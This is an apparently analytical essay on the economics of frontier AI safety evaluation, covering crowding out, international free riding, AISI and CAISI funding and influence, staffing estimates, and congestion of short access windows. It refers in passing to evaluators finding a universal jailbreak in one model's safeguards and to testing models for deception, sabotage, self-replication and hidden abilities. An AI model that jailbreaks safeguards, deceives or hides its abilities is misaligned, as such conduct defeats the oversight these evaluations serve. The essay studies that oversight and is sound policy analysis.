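When a government starts to pay for evaluation, developers may spend less. Suppose one developer in the example is paying for 8 months, the point at which it would stop anyway, and a public institute adds 5. The developer now needs to buy only 3, and the total remains 8. If the institute buys 24 months, the developer buys none, so the total rises by only 16.

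*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) analyses this displacement, known as crowding out, in a general model. Each person divides their wealth between private spending and contributions to a public good, taking everyone else's contributions as given. Others' contributions work like extra wealth because they provide something the person would otherwise have paid for. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, write the total amount of the public good that contributor $i$ wants as $\zeta(w_i + g_{-i})$, where $w_i$ is the contributor's wealth, $g_{-i}$ is what everyone else contributes, and $\zeta$ is an increasing function.

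To see what follows, suppose two developers have budgets of 100 and 80, and each wants total spending on shared evaluation to be 40% of its own budget plus whatever the other spends. The richer one contributes 32.5 and the poorer one 12.5, which makes 45. Both conditions hold, because 45 is 40% of 100 + 12.5 and also 40% of 80 + 32.5. Now the government decides to spend 10 on evaluation:

- If it taxes each developer 5, their contributions fall to 27.5 and 7.5. Adding the government's 10 gives 45 again, so the programme has changed nothing.
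- If it taxes people who weren't contributing, the developers give 28.75 and 8.75, and the total rises to 47.5. The government's 10 displaces 7.5 and adds 2.5.

*Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists among the model's surprises that contributors who are taxed to fund the good cut their own contributions by the same amount (complete crowding out). Another is that moving money between contributors does not change the total. If the richer developer gives 5 of its budget to the poorer one, their contributions become 27.5 and 17.5, which still add up to 45. Both results require every contributor to keep contributing, so a tax or transfer large enough to reduce someone's contribution to zero can change the total.

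These figures don't apply directly to evaluation, because the model treats a month paid for by the government as a perfect substitute for one paid for by a developer. A developer that hires METR may earn credit with customers that a government test wouldn't bring, and it may learn more about its own model. Andreoni's *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* found incomplete crowding out in a laboratory experiment and took this as evidence that people get some private benefit from contributing. Companies may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but reputation could give them a similar benefit. In a later version of the model, Barbieri and Malueg show that displacement can also exceed one for one when contributors don't know how much the others value the good. Any estimate of what a public institute adds should therefore allow for the testing that developers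 stop paying for.

### Free riding between governments

Governments, like developers, can wait for others to pay. British taxpayers paid for AISI's testing of Mythos Preview, but the report was free to banks in Frankfurt and Chicago. The Oxford-led paper *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that states, companies and research institutions may all invest too little in safety because each can benefit from what the others do. It adds that a state may also hold back for security reasons, if it fears that a rival will put the same resources into offensive capabilities or economic advantage.

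If the public in the example is divided equally among three countries, the next month of testing is worth $10 - G/3$ to each. A government that counts only its own citizens stops at 12 months, when another month is worth exactly the 6 it costs. Another month is also worth 6 to each of the other two governments, so they add nothing. The world has 12 months of testing, half the optimum, even though every government has served its own citizens sensibly.

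The total rises if one country receives most of the public's benefit. A single government with two-thirds of that benefit would buy 21 months. Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's idea to AI safety, suggesting that great powers might supply it out of self-interest while other countries share the benefit. They also warn that great powers acting alone may speed up the race between them, which would undo some of the gain.

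Blomquist and colleagues describe three patterns of international provision for AI safety in general, and evaluation involves all three. In "best-shot" problems, one good solution is enough for everyone. Much of test design is like this, since one excellent public method can serve every country. In "weakest-link" problems, the least protected place sets the level of safety for all. Whether developers get tested at all is closer to this case, because a dangerous model from an untested developer can cause harm far from where it was trained. Other work, such as agreeing on common standards, depends on the combined effort of many countries. A powerful state can solve the best-shot part by itself, but extra testing of its own developers can't make up for untested models elsewhere.

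A government that free rides on foreign tests may never see the findings, particularly if they are classified, and it can't choose what the testers look for. That is a good reason for a country to pay for some evaluators of its own, even if they repeat work done abroad.

Calling safety a global public good could do some harm. Blomquist and colleagues worry that the label spreads responsibility so widely that the leading developers and states escape their share. Companies may also invest less in learning about safety if they expect to have to give away what they learn. And developing countries may suspect that safety requirements will slow their access to AI. These objections concern how to divide the burden. They don't reduce the value that other countries get from a good evaluation, so they don't weaken the argument that evaluation may be underprovided.

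### Tests that may be overprovided

There can be too little evaluation overall and still too much of some kinds. Leicht, writing around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, argues that attention favours dramatic tests of capability. Findings that a new model can do something frightening attract a lot of media coverage, and the headline is much the same whether the model did it in 1% of trials or 50%. Tests of propensity, meaning what a model is likely to do when nobody pushes it, produce less exciting results. Developers may also welcome alarming findings, because a model that can scheme or break into networks sounds powerful. They can promote such findings through the access they grant and the results they feature at launch.

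Publicity of this kind breaks Proposition 4's assumption that the producer earns only a fraction of a test's social value, and so never has a reason to test too much. Suppose a demonstration costs 6, brings the developer 8 in publicity and gives everyone else information worth 2. If the publicity merely draws customers away from rivals, society gains 2 and loses 6, but the developer still runs the demonstration because its own gain of 8 exceeds the cost.

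Esposito and Zhang describe a related distortion in which companies influence the content of tests. In their model, the weight of question $j$ in a test is

$$\omega_j = \omega_j^0 + \lambda\,\ell_i\,a_{ij},$$

where $\omega_j^0$ is the weight it would otherwise have, $\ell_i$ is the effort that company $i$ puts into influencing the test, $\lambda$ is how open the test is to influence, and $a_{ij}$ records whether the question favours that company. The incentive to exert influence grows with $\lambda$ and with the rewards for a high score. In practice, a company may not need to adjust any weights, because it can get the same effect by choosing which questions to include. Esposito and Zhang conclude that markets produce too few independent tests and too many that flatter their makers.

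Both arguments are about incentives, and neither includes a count of wasteful evaluations. Some practice is also inconsistent with them. For example, METR corrected its GPT-5.4 estimate, and the correction made the model look less impressive. Still, the arguments are a reason not to measure provision by the number of tests or the length of a launch document. Demonstrations done for show also use up analysts' time, so too many of them can lead to too little testing of other kinds.

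### Tests that change no decision

An evaluation protects people only if somebody acts on it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cost the public 100. Fixing it before release would cost 20. Without a test, it is better to release the model and accept an expected loss of 10 than to spend 20 on a precaution that will probably turn out to be unnecessary. A perfect test lets the developer spend the 20 only when the flaw is there. More generally, the test is worth

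$$p \times d \times a \times (L - F),$$

where $p$ is the chance of a flaw, $d$ the chance that the test detects it, $a$ the chance that the developer then fixes it, $L$ the loss from leaving it alone and $F$ the cost of the fix. If the test always detects the flaw and the developer always acts, this comes to 0.1 × 80, or 8. An evaluator-month at 6 is then worth buying. But if the developer acts on fewer than three findings in four, the test is worth less than it costs, and if the developer would release the model regardless, the test is worth nothing at any price.

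The same reasoning lowers the optimum in the main example. If only half of the findings that matter to the public lead to action, the public's value for the next month falls to $15 - G/2$, and the optimum drops from 24 months to 19.6. The developers' pool of 17 months would then be nearly enough. Anyone arguing for much more evaluation therefore has to explain who will act on the results.

People other than developers can also act on test findings. A network owner can respond to a warning whatever the developer does, and a legislator may use the findings to write later laws. Some findings also lead directly to repairs, as with the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. There is less evidence that outside tests have stopped a release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, but it did so on its own judgement of the model's capabilities.

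Leicht thinks that evaluation results without consequences can do active harm. If a developer releases a model after evaluators report alarming capabilities, the danger may be real, which would make the release a scandal. Or the finding may matter only as a sign of where the technology is heading, in which case presenting it with alarm will make later warnings easier to dismiss. He proposes that someone, not necessarily the evaluator, turn results into clear recommendations about release. Outsiders could then at least check afterwards whether a warning had been justified.

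Some critics on the online forum LessWrong go further and argue that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely this is and how to make systems safe. The critics say a developer should therefore have to show that its work is safe before it continues. Under outside evaluation, a developer can currently proceed unless somebody else finds a danger, and charities and taxpayers often pay for the search. The critics also think outside evaluation takes people and money away from campaigns for binding law.

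Defenders on the same forum reply that AI laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators helped bring about some of them. They compare AI regulation to drug regulation in the US, where strict requirements came only after decades of weaker rules. A law that requires proof of safety will also be easier to enforce if some people already know how to test for it.

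The critics' point about diverted effort fits easily into the Samuelson condition, because the true cost of an evaluator-month is the value of what the evaluator could otherwise have done. If campaigning for a law were worth 10 a month, the optimum would fall from 24 months to 20. The critics' rule on the burden of proof would change developers' incentives. A developer that couldn't release a model without evidence of safety would stand to lose all the income from the release, so it would probably buy far more than 8 months of testing. Demand for evaluators could well rise, with developers paying more of the bill.

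Requiring proof of safety before release would help only if tests could supply that proof. Evaluators can always try more ways to draw out a model's capabilities, so they are much better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at showing that it can't. AISI says that it does not aim to designate any system as safe. If no affordable amount of testing could settle the question, requiring proof of safety would in effect prohibit release, and buying more evaluator-months wouldn't change that.

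## How much evaluation capacity exists and how much is called for

The incentives to underprovide evaluation suggest that the world buys too little of it, but they don't show how large the gap is. Measuring the gap requires counting existing evaluators and their work, and estimating how many evaluators are needed. The count is incomplete, and the estimates of need differ by a factor of ten or more.

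### Evaluations cited in system cards

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, matches every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Others did the remaining 166 or so, an average of just over two per card. The same outside organizations appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

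Funding is also concentrated, with a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources supporting much of the outside work. If one of these funders withdrew, several evaluators could lose staff at once, and so several developers could lose a tester.

A count of citations doesn't measure effort. If a card lists five internal tests that took one staff week each and two outside tests that took eight each, outsiders did 29% of the tests but 76% of the work. In practice, the internal tests could equally be the ones that take more work. The mapping also covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it omits the funding of any assessor the developer doesn't name, and it may omit classified government tests. The 68% is best read as the share of publicly reported tests that developers do themselves.

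Outsiders do more evaluation in some other fields. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports by developers and 248 third-party sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. It found a stark division of labour, with sparse and often superficial reporting by the developers themselves. Researchers can study many of these subjects after release without the developer's permission, but they need that permission to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, which may be part of the reason so few outsiders do so.

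### The British and American institutes

The best figures on staff and money are for the two government institutes.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66m | $10m, plus about $5m from a loan in 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's |
| Work done | More than 30 models by December 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Planned increase | A further £120m | $20m a year under a pending bill |

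The British figures come mostly from AISI itself, which also lists priority access to public computing power worth more than £1.5 billion. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had roughly 100 staff in May 2026. AISI employs policy, operations and strategy teams too, so the newspaper may have counted only technical staff.

Press reports differ on how far CAISI's funding in the US trails AISI's in the UK, depending on whether they count a loan to CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 as $10m, the same as in each of the two years before. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year, $10m loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of $15m, and puts AISI's funding at almost six times that. Associated Press'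 *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) leaves out the loan and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Both ratios are consistent with AISI's £66m, which at $1.30 to the pound is about $86m, or 5.7 times $15m and 8.6 times $10m.

CAISI's headcount has to be inferred. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. If AISI employs between 100 and 200 people in all, CAISI has fewer than 70 and perhaps fewer than 35.

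AISI's and CAISI's totals aren't comparable, because AISI counts models and CAISI counts evaluations, and a single model can go through several evaluations. CAISI's duties also include testing foreign models. AISI tested 30 models over about two years, or around 15 a year. Dividing its 100 technical staff among 15 models gives six to seven staff years per model at most, since the same people also design tests, do research and work with Britain's security agencies.

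Both budgets may grow. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120m for AISI, with no stated period for spending it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, says the institute received £240m in 2025, which would last just over three and a half years at £66m a year. If the new money covers a similar period, it adds about £33m a year and raises the institute's annual budget by half. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the same government budget set aside £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The unit's investigators will presumably need many of the same skills as evaluators.

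In the US, a bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would give CAISI $20m a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that CAISI probably needed closer to $100m, though FedScoop reports that he also thought nobody could yet know the exact amount. A $100m budget would make CAISI slightly larger than AISI is now.

The two institutes alone give too low a total, because a full count would include the staff and budgets of METR, Apollo Research, the commercial testers and the European Commission's AI Office. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the private side as a small number of evaluators that often concentrate on particular risks. The six-person embedded teams from METR and Apollo give some idea of scale. The total is also less useful than it looks because testers specialise, and a biosecurity tester with a free month can't do much for a developer that needs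 somebody to attack its network.

### CAISI's influence on decisions

More funding might not give CAISI more influence over government decisions about AI models. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that CAISI had only a minor role. Its staff seem to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, but the tests apparently had little effect on the decision. A group of senior officials and business leaders with access to the president had far more influence.

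In June, White House officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre has also lacked stable leadership. One director lost the job within days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has since served as acting director. By November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think the closer connection could bring the centre more prominence and money.

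AISI has no regulatory powers either, but its findings seem to have more influence. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This comparison may be unfair to CAISI, since classified findings wouldn't appear on a public card, and OpenAI has credited CAISI with finding serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

CAISI's lack of influence makes expanding it less valuable, because tests do little good if nobody acts on the results. Developers can still fix problems that CAISI reports to them privately, whatever the White House does. The June bill would write CAISI's role into law, which might help it keep staff and resist political pressure, but it would not require anyone to follow its advice.

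### Staffing estimates from other industries

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, made one of the few numerical estimates of need. After studying who audits whom in nine high-risk settings, from aircraft certification to financial accounting, they estimated that a public body would need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI in a country with an industry the size of America's.

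The method is to find how many public employees work on audits in another industry, divide by that industry's revenue, and multiply by the revenue of the US AI industry, which they took to be $25 billion. With *S* for audit staff and *R* for revenue in billions of dollars, the number of staff for AI is

$$N = \frac{S}{R} \times 25.$$

The aviation estimate starts from the Federal Aviation Administration's workforce plan. The flight standards service had 5,140 staff and three areas of responsibility. If staff are split equally among them, 1,713 people work in the area that includes inspection, and removing enforcement, one of that area's five activities, leaves 1,370. Two of the aircraft certification service's six tasks count as auditing, so its 1,354 staff add about 452, for a total of 1,822. Dividing by US commercial aircraft revenue, estimated at about $63 billion, gives 28.9 auditors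 per billion dollars, or about 723 for a $25 billion industry. The reported range is 600 to 900.

The figure for cybersecurity at nuclear power plants is less sound. Stein and colleagues count 36 staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, rounded to 40 in their summary, and divide by $0.36 billion. This gives 100 staff per billion dollars, but their appendix lists 66.7, which is the ratio for 24 staff. The published range of 1,250 to 2,000 is based on the lower ratio, while the stated inputs would give 2,500. The 36 staff also work across three programmes, and only one of these, with 12 staff, covers cybersecurity. Counting only those 12 would give about 830.

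A larger problem is that the nuclear ratio divides by the $0.36 billion that US nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity, whereas the aviation ratio divides by the industry's sales. Dividing by the nuclear industry's revenue, which is far larger, would give a far smaller ratio. To apply the nuclear ratio consistently, one would multiply it by AI companies' security spending rather than their total revenue.

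The method produces very different numbers for the seven regimes to which they apply it.

| Regime | Public audit staff | Staff per $1 billion | Published range for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, nuclear plants | 36 | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.9 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity, power grid | 11 | 13.6 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Radio devices | 8 | 0.24 | Under 30 |
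| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | 0.19 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | 2 | About 0 | Under 30 |

The answer of "hundreds" therefore depends on which industries AI resembles. Public bodies do more of the auditing themselves where harm to outsiders could be severe, risks are uncertain, information is sensitive and a few firms dominate. In accounting, private firms do most of the auditing and the public body mainly supervises them. Stein and colleagues place AI nearer to aviation and nuclear power than to accounting. But on their scale of 1 to 3, AI could score from 1.7 to 2.86, a range that extends from below the power grid's 1.86 to above nuclear cybersecurity's 2.66.

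They call the calculation "a first, simplistic estimate" and point out that an industry's size doesn't necessarily determine its demand for audits. They also didn't measure whether any of the nine regimes works well. If aviation has too few or too many inspectors, scaling its staffing to AI carries over the mistake.

The AI industry has grown quickly since 2024, and the formula increases staff in proportion to revenue. At $100 billion in revenue, the aviation ratio gives about 2,900 auditors, and at $250 billion about 7,200. These numbers are a poor measure of the need for testing before release. If a chatbot's subscribers double, its revenue roughly doubles, but there is still only one model to test. Wider use makes an undetected flaw more harmful, which is a reason to test each model more thoroughly, but it doesn't imply a fixed number of auditors per dollar of revenue.

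### Estimates from the tests themselves

The same paper gives a second estimate, built up from individual tasks, which fits the problem better. Eleven people with AI auditing experience, from developers, regulators, universities and non-profits, estimated how much work each part of an audit takes for one model. They gave figures for early 2024 and for one to three years later if the risks turned out to be high.

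Automated benchmarks take one to three people a week, even in the high-risk case. The experts thought four other kinds of test would each take 10 to 100 people a month: expert probing for weapons-related knowledge, tests of behaviour such as deception and self-replication, studies of how people use the model, and assessments of its wider effects on society. Together, these four would take 40 to 400 staff months per model.

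At AISI's pace of about 15 models a year, that is 600 to 6,000 staff months, or 50 to 500 people working full time. Adding up the low ends and the high ends exaggerates the spread somewhat, since the four estimates are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction. Even so, AISI's 100 or more technical staff could be more than enough for these tests or only a fifth of what the tests require. One institute could do this work for every country that trusts its results, so each government wouldn't need this many staff of its own.

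The cost of evaluating each model may also be rising. *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (MLex, 2026) reports that AISI warned in July 2026 that tests with a small computing budget can understate what a model could do in a cyber-attack, and that the most informative evaluations may be expensive. Adding computing power requires money more than staff, although someone still has to read the longer records of what the model did.

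Funders have reached a similar view, though without giving a number. *Request for Proposals* from Open Philanthropy, which has been a main supporter of this work, opens with the claim that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play". It asks for harder tests, a better science of evaluation and improved access for outsiders, so it is about the quality of evaluations as much as their quantity.

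### New demand from laws and agreements

Demand for outside evaluation has depended largely on the goodwill of a few companies, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes. Several laws and agreements now add to that demand, but most do not call for a new test of each model before release.

| Measure | Status | What it calls for | New outside test before release? |
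|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | Yearly independent audit of compliance, from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 | Bill | Private bodies that certify developers or models | Not as a general duty |
| California AB 1405 | Bill | Registration and conduct rules for AI auditors | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | Classified tests of cyber capability | Yes |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Independent auditors check that systems work as intended | Not specifically |
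| EU code of practice | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | Outside evaluation under specified conditions | Often |

The clearest new duty is in Illinois, where, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), each large developer of frontier models must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company follows the law, including whether it has published a safety framework that explains how it uses outside assessors. A company could pass with little outside testing if it described its approach accurately.

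The two California bills, as introduced in 2025, are mainly about who may certify or audit AI systems. SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify them, and certification would give a developer some protection in court. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors. Both bills could enlarge the market for auditors without requiring any additional tests of frontier models.

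The executive order of June 2026, which concerns testing before release, sets up a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. A model above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government's request for up to 30 days of access applies to these models before their first release to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation wants federally funded research centres to act as outside assessors, because they already have cleared staff and secure facilities. Adopting this idea would add evaluators that today's counts leave out. Hindustan Times reported that some officials complained the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so part of the new demand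 may replace existing tests rather than add to them.

Under the White House accord of September 2026, companies agreed to work with independent auditors who assess whether AI systems work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This agreement could mean a full examination of each new model or a yearly review of company procedures. The administration hasn't said how it will check that companies do either.

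The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the code requires independent outside assessors under specified conditions, but that there is little agreement on the scope of their assessments or how anyone should act on the results. The code excuses a developer that searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. A shortage of evaluators in the EU therefore reduces the amount of testing without delaying releases.

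Compliance audits also take much less work than deep tests. By the experts' figures in Stein and colleagues, auditing a company's procedures for managing quality and risk takes roughly 5 to 38 staff weeks. If five large developers each needed one audit a year, the total would be 25 to 190 staff weeks, or at most about four people working full time. Illinois's audits may go further, but they would have to be many times larger to match the 40 to 400 staff months that the expensive tests take for one model. Much of the work also suits accountants and compliance specialists, who are easier to find than people who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

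The draft Great American AI Act could add more. Transformer reports that it would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. Its sponsors had not introduced the bill by July 2026, and its chances of passing in that Congress were poor.

### Smallness and underprovision

Under the Samuelson condition, there is too little evaluation only if one more month of it would be worth more than it costs, so a small evaluation sector may still be large enough. Headcounts don't show whether another month would be worth the cost. Neither does the fact that developers do 68% of reported tests themselves, since their staff may be the cheapest people to do routine work.

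The results of existing tests are better evidence. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star. If another month of testing would reveal little, some of those models should have had no major gaps. However, a skilled attacker may always be able to find another way around a model's safeguards. In that case, every test will find a gap no matter how much testing has already been done, and closing that gap may make the public hardly any safer.

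Developers also seem to expect evaluators to be scarce. In its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises outside evaluation of models that warrant deeper testing only "when available and feasible". The EU code has an exemption for developers that search for an evaluator and find none. Such clauses would have little use if evaluators were plentiful, so their existence suggests that someone thought they might be needed. They don't show how often a developer has looked for an evaluator and found none, and they are also convenient for a company that would rather not look.

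The US has about five times Britain's population and is home to most of the leading developers, yet its civilian institute has between an eighth and a sixth of the British institute's budget. If £66m a year is worth spending to protect Britain, a similar amount should easily be worth spending to protect the US. The US may be free riding on British tests, which it can do openly because the two institutes have agreed to share research and model testing. It may be spending more through classified agencies, which the $10m doesn't include. Or it may value the tests less because its officials make little use of them. Americans would be reasonably well protected only in the first two cases, and only if somebody passes on the findings.

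Together, the figures are good evidence that the US civilian institute is too small for the work legislators and developers expect of it, and weaker evidence that the world has too little deep testing. The size of any shortage is very uncertain, since the same tests might need 50 people or 500. Evaluators could narrow that range with fairly little effort by publishing how many staff weeks each evaluation took and what the developer changed as a result.

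## How shared evaluators become congested

An evaluator may have enough staff for the year as a whole but too few in a month when several developers want tests at once. Economists call this congestion, a loss of speed or quality for existing users when another user arrives. One standard account comes from fishing, where too many boats crowd onto the same ground, and another comes from the study of queues, where users wait. Both need changes to fit AI evaluation, mainly because developers rarely wait.

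### Overuse under open access

*The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) explains why rich fishing grounds that belong to nobody earn so little. A skipper goes to sea if an average boat's catch will cover the cost of the trip. He has no reason to count the fish that other boats would have caught if he had stayed in port. Boats therefore keep joining until the average boat only breaks even and the ground yields no surplus over the cost of fishing it. Gordon called that surplus economic rent, and he thought most problems described as depletion or overexploitation reflected its absence.

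Evaluators would face the same problem under open access, a rule under which anyone may use a resource without a price or quota. Suppose they have 60 staff weeks and must share them equally among all the models that developers submit. Each model takes 4 weeks to set up. The value of a test to its developer is the square root of the weeks left after that, so each further week adds less than the one before. Submitting a model costs the developer 1, mostly in lawyers' and engineers' time. With $n$ models, each developer gains

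$$\sqrt{\frac{60}{n}-4}\;-\;1.$$

Developers keep submitting models until the net gain from submitting falls to zero, at $n = 12$. Each model then gets 5 weeks, 4 of which are spent on set-up, and the remaining week of testing is worth exactly the cost of applying.

| Models submitted | Weeks of testing for each | Net gain to each developer | Net value to all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 6.48 | 6.5 |
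| 4 | 11 | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.83 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 0.87 | 7.0 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The developers as a group do best when four of them submit models. A fifth would still gain 1.83 by joining, so it joins, but the other four lose about 1.95 in total because their tests get shorter. With twelve models, set-up takes 48 of the 60 weeks. The twelve tests together are worth 12, less than the 13.3 that four tests were worth, and the developers have also paid 12 to submit them.

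Set-up time causes much of the damage. If set-up took no time, the best number of models would be 15 rather than 4, and the net value would be 15. Test software that evaluators can reuse across models therefore relieves congestion as well as saving money.

Overfishing this year leaves fewer fish to breed for the next, but evaluators get a new 60 weeks however badly everyone used the last 60. Evaluators can currently turn developers away, so the example describes what would happen if a law or public pressure stopped them.

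### When the public gains from each test

A charge of 2 for each submission would prevent the overuse in the example. With four models in the pool, each developer gains 2.32 before the charge and is willing to pay it. A fifth developer would gain only 1.83, so it would not submit.

However, testing a model may also benefit the public. A developer ignores that benefit, which leads it to test too little, and also ignores the burden on other developers, which leads it to test too much. Whether the charge helps depends on how much the public gains and whether that gain varies with the length of the test. Under open access, the number of models is 12 in every row of this table.

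| What the public gains | Best number of models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| 2 for each model tested, however briefly | 11 |
| 4 for each model tested, however briefly | 14 |
| As much as the test is worth to the developer | 6 |
| Ten times what the test is worth to the developer | 7 |

In the first case, a brief test protects the public as well as a long one. When a twelfth developer joins, the other eleven lose about 2.3 in total. Twelve developers are too many if the public gains less than that from each tested model, because congestion outweighs the public benefit. The public benefit outweighs congestion once the gain exceeds about 2.8, and twelve is then too few. If the public gains 4 from each tested model, a charge of 2 would cut the total value to everyone from 48 to about 25, because eight models would go untested.

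If the public gains only from thorough tests, crowding hurts it as well as the developers. It would then want to limit the number of models tested, however highly it valued tests. Even if it valued them ten times as highly as developers do, it would want only seven models tested, because with more, evaluators would spend too much of their time on set-up.

Some real evaluations produce useful results in a short time, and others do not. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that when AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it found a universal jailbreak, a general technique for bypassing the safeguards, after six hours of expert work. Those six hours were clearly worthwhile, although they exclude AISI's preparation and its experience with earlier models. Apollo Research, by contrast, had three days to look for deception and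 sabotage in GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in so short a time were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Deterring submissions is therefore more likely to do harm when evaluators are looking for weaknesses in safeguards than when they are studying how a model behaves with no indication that it is being watched.

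A charge also does harm whenever evaluators have staff to spare. Testing one more model then barely affects the other developers, so the charge has no congestion to relieve. A flat charge deters the developers that expect to gain least from a test. Some of these have harmless models, but others may have good reason to fear the result, and the public would most like their models to be tested.

### Queues and fixed launch dates

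In the simplest model of a queue, models arrive at random, one team tests them in order of arrival, and the length of a test varies at random too. If the team can test $\mu$ models a month and $\lambda$ arrive, the average time from a model's arrival to the end of its test is

$$\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}\ \text{months},$$

as long as $\lambda$ is smaller than $\mu$. With a capacity of 2 models a month and 1 arrival, the average is 1 month. With 1.8 arrivals it is 5 months. The test itself takes half a month on average in both cases, so the wait before it grows from half a month to four and a half.

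The formula follows from two others. If the team is busy for a share $\rho = \lambda/\mu$ of the time, the average number of models waiting or under test is $\rho/(1-\rho)$. By Little's law, that number also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each model spends in the system. At 1.8 arrivals a month, $\rho$ is 0.9 and there are nine models in the system on average. Dividing nine by 1.8 gives an average time of 5 months per model.

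A team that is idle only a tenth of the time can therefore be badly congested, and a small increase in capacity can help a lot. Raising capacity from 2 to 2.2 models a month would halve the average time, from 5 months to 2.5. Models have to wait because they arrive at uneven intervals and take varying amounts of time to test. If they arrived at even intervals and each took exactly half a month to test, 1.8 a month would cause no waiting.

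Frontier developers don't normally join a queue like this, because they set the launch date themselves and release the model whether or not the evaluator has finished. In the busier queue above, only about one model in ten would get through within half a month of arriving. The true share would be somewhat higher, since models that launched would leave the queue and shorten it. An evaluator with a two-week access window can't make developers take turns for months, so it has to test several models at once, each less thoroughly, or decline some of them. The resulting congestion is harder to measure than a waiting list, because it takes the form of fewer attempts at each task, skipped tests and a note in a report that time was limited.

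Set-up takes up a larger share of a short testing window than of a long one. If fitting the test software to a new model takes two working days, a window of 20 working days leaves 18 for testing, while a window of three leaves one. AISI tries to avoid this problem by designing its experiments before the model arrives, which only works if it knows that a model is coming.

Developers sometimes move launch dates because of concern about what a model can do. OpenAI delayed Astra earlier in 2026 because of its cyber capability, according to The Next Web (2026), and then released it in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 began in June as a preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government. Neither account mentions a developer waiting for an evaluator to become free, but staged releases can still give evaluators some extra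 days before most users get the model.

### Access windows in 2025 and 2026

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the best public list of access windows, compiled from system cards and evaluators' own reports. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The table adds Apollo's window for Astra, which comes from OpenAI's system card.

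| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time for testing or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week each |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
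| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
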